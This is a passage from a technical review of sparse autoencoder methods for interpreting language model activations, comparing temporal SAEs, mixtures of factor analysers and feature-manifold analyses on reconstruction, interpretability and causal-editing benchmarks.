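An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ from earlier tokens, using the current token to weight them. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK step then encodes the rest of the activation as the new code $z_{n,t}$. The method still assumes sparse features and independence between tokens for the new code, but drops both assumptions for the predictable code.

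The method reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs did. On web text, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 78% for TopK and 79% for BatchTopK. But its codes represent different things from the SAEs' codes. Lubana and colleagues separated the slowly changing part of each activation sequence from the quickly changing part, then scored each part's similarity to the codes from 0 to 1.

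| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal, new part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Temporal, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

An SAE mixes the two kinds of signal, perhaps partly through the dense latents that track context. In 50 artificial stories, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens belonged to the same event, while SAE codes had low similarity in both cases. In conversations, predictable codes also separated the user's words from the assistant's.

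But a weighted average of earlier tokens changes slowly almost by construction. Averaging an SAE's latents over earlier tokens and repeating these tests would show how much of the advantage comes from smoothing alone.

One experiment is harder to explain as smoothing. The researchers placed nine words on a grid and gave the model a long sequence of words generated by a random walk between neighbours. Projections of the activations reproduced the grid, and so did the predictable codes, but the SAE codes reproduced it only partially. For four of the nine words, replacing a token's predictable code with another word's changed the model's next-word predictions as the grid implied. Essentially no edit to the SAE codes had that effect.

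The predictable part makes up 74% to 80% of the reconstruction by length, but on its own it explains only 11% to 17% of the variance. A large vector that was the same on every token would be perfectly predictable but explain no variance, so some of the predictable part may be a common component that an SAE can store in its offset. The split also depends on depth. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the new part made up most of the reconstruction, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that the SAE's assumptions may suit such layers better.

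### Regions instead of directions

Features can also depend on each other because activations fall into clusters. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model this with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a set of Gaussian regions that each have their own centre and directions of variation. In region $k$, an activation is

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre, $W_k$ contains ten directions, $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector and $\epsilon$ is independent noise in each coordinate. Each activation belongs to one region, although the fitted model can divide its estimate between several. Regions are thus sparse but strongly dependent, since belonging to one excludes the others. Within a region, all ten coordinates are usually nonzero.

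The researchers fitted models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They initialised the regions' centres by clustering, then used gradient descent to maximise the probability of the data. Some regions covered one word, such as "National", and their directions separated different uses of the word, such as in sports leagues and government committees. Others covered a theme, such as film genres. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's became mostly word-specific, while most of Llama's stayed thematic.

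MFA and SAEs were compared on interpretability by splitting 50 activations per method into parts and measuring the share of the parts' total length that came from interpretable ones. This share was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs. The comparison favours MFA because MFA has just two parts, the centre of a region and the offset from it, and the centre includes whatever component all activations share. An SAE has many parts, and its own offset wasn't counted. The criteria also differed. For SAEs, a language model judged whether a latent's existing description matched the context, while for MFA's local offset, people judged whether the nearest activations in the region had something in common.

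A causal editing test, similar to the one for frozen dictionaries, gives a better comparison. The edited properties include a city's continent and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table shows accuracy and includes, for reference, DAS, a method that learns its directions from labelled examples.

| Model and property | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
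| Gemma 2 2B, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beat SAEs on all eight tests. When only the centres of the Gemma regions were used, accuracy stayed about the same for the three geographical properties but fell from 80% to 39% for answer position. Some properties therefore seem to be encoded by which region an activation falls in, and others by directions within the region. However, Shafran and colleagues trained MFA on the benchmark's training data and took the SAE scores from published results, so the two methods may not have had equally relevant data.

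In most settings, moving activations towards a region's centre also steered the model's text better than adding an SAE latent's direction. The median score was roughly twice as high in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. Prompting and a supervised method did better than both.

These results show that regions are useful units, but they don't rule out sparse features, which can also produce clusters if some combinations of features are much more common than others. For natural images, researchers settled a similar question by comparing how much probability each model assigned to held-out data. The same comparison between MFA and a probabilistic sparse-coding model would be more informative than benchmark scores.

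### Features on curved surfaces

A feature manifold is a feature whose values lie on a curve or surface in several dimensions. The simplest example is a circle, with coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. If all angles are equally likely, the coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent, because their squares always add up to 1. The feature as a whole can still be rare and add linearly to other features.

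As we saw, a curved feature can absorb latents that rarer features need. On a circle, Michaud and colleagues found that an L1 SAE can keep reducing its loss by giving each latent a shorter arc. Suppose feature frequencies follow the same power law as before, with exponent $-(1+\alpha)$, and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it receives $n$ latents. If $\beta < \alpha$, the number of features that an SAE with $N$ latents finds grows only as

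$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found only about fivefold. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$.

We don't know which case applies to language models. Michaud and colleagues measured how often latents were active in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The frequencies fell with rank, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and they took this to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But if the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, as in their model, the measured exponents give an $\alpha$ of −0.43 and −0.26, which would put the SAEs in the harmless case, at least over the measured range. Whichever $\alpha$ is right, absorption can make latent frequencies differ from feature frequencies.

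Other evidence suggests that this problem is limited. As we saw with dense directions, SAEs in their experiments stopped adding useful latents early if a feature varied in strength as well as angle. If many latents shared one surface, we would also expect many nearly identical decoder directions, but the Gemma SAEs had few. In one of these SAEs, whenever a latent's nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, that neighbour was permanently inactive.

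### How much does the wrong prior matter?

An SAE's prior affects which dictionary is learned, even if we treat the prior only as a fitting device and don't believe it. In many statistical problems, enough data outweigh a poor prior, but in an SAE every new token comes with new latents, and the prior applies to all of them. In the absorption example, both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so the penalty alone determines the choice between them, no matter how many tokens we collect.

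The defence works much better for independence between tokens. Shuffling a corpus doesn't change the best L1 dictionary, so dependence between tokens can't by itself make the SAE learn wrong directions. But the SAE doesn't use information that could help it separate slow signals from fast ones. Shuffling also wouldn't remove variation in the number of active features, which a TopK SAE can't adapt to.

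Sparse coding can also work when features are somewhat dependent. In *Feature Hedging*, SAEs with enough latents learned the true directions of two features even though the second was twice as likely when the first was present. The second feature appeared alone on 7.5% of data points, which a latent merging the two features would have reconstructed badly. If two features are together on a share $c$ of tokens and the second is alone on a share $q$, an L1 penalty tilts the second latent towards the first by roughly $\lambda c/(2q)$ radians when the tilt is small. In this experiment $c$ is 5%, so $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a tilt of only about 2 degrees. As $q$ approaches zero, the approximation fails and absorption occurs.

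This result supports SAEs only when features are correlated but not hierarchical and there are enough latents for all of them. Chanin and colleagues argue that real SAEs almost certainly have too few latents. Hierarchies are also common in language, since every specific word or topic belongs to broader categories.

Latents can still be useful without being independent. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive a limit on the side effects of changing one feature's strength. The part of this limit due to the change itself depends on how much feature directions overlap, not on how often features occur together. They fine-tuned an SAE with a penalty on this overlap, then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around it. Edits became more isolated, while accuracy on maths problems stayed about the same. For example, when they replaced a latent for "Mike" with one for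 the prefix "aqua", the model solved a maths problem correctly but wrote about Aquaman. They tested edits on only 12 latents, all for first names, in a model they had adapted to the SAE.

The survey by Shi and colleagues similarly lists absorption and hedging as documented failures but concludes that recovered features help with detection and intervention in particular settings. How much these failures matter depends on the use. The latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 despite missing "short", which may be good enough for exploring what a model represents. A latent with gaps like that wouldn't be adequate for a monitor that has to catch every instance of a dangerous behaviour.
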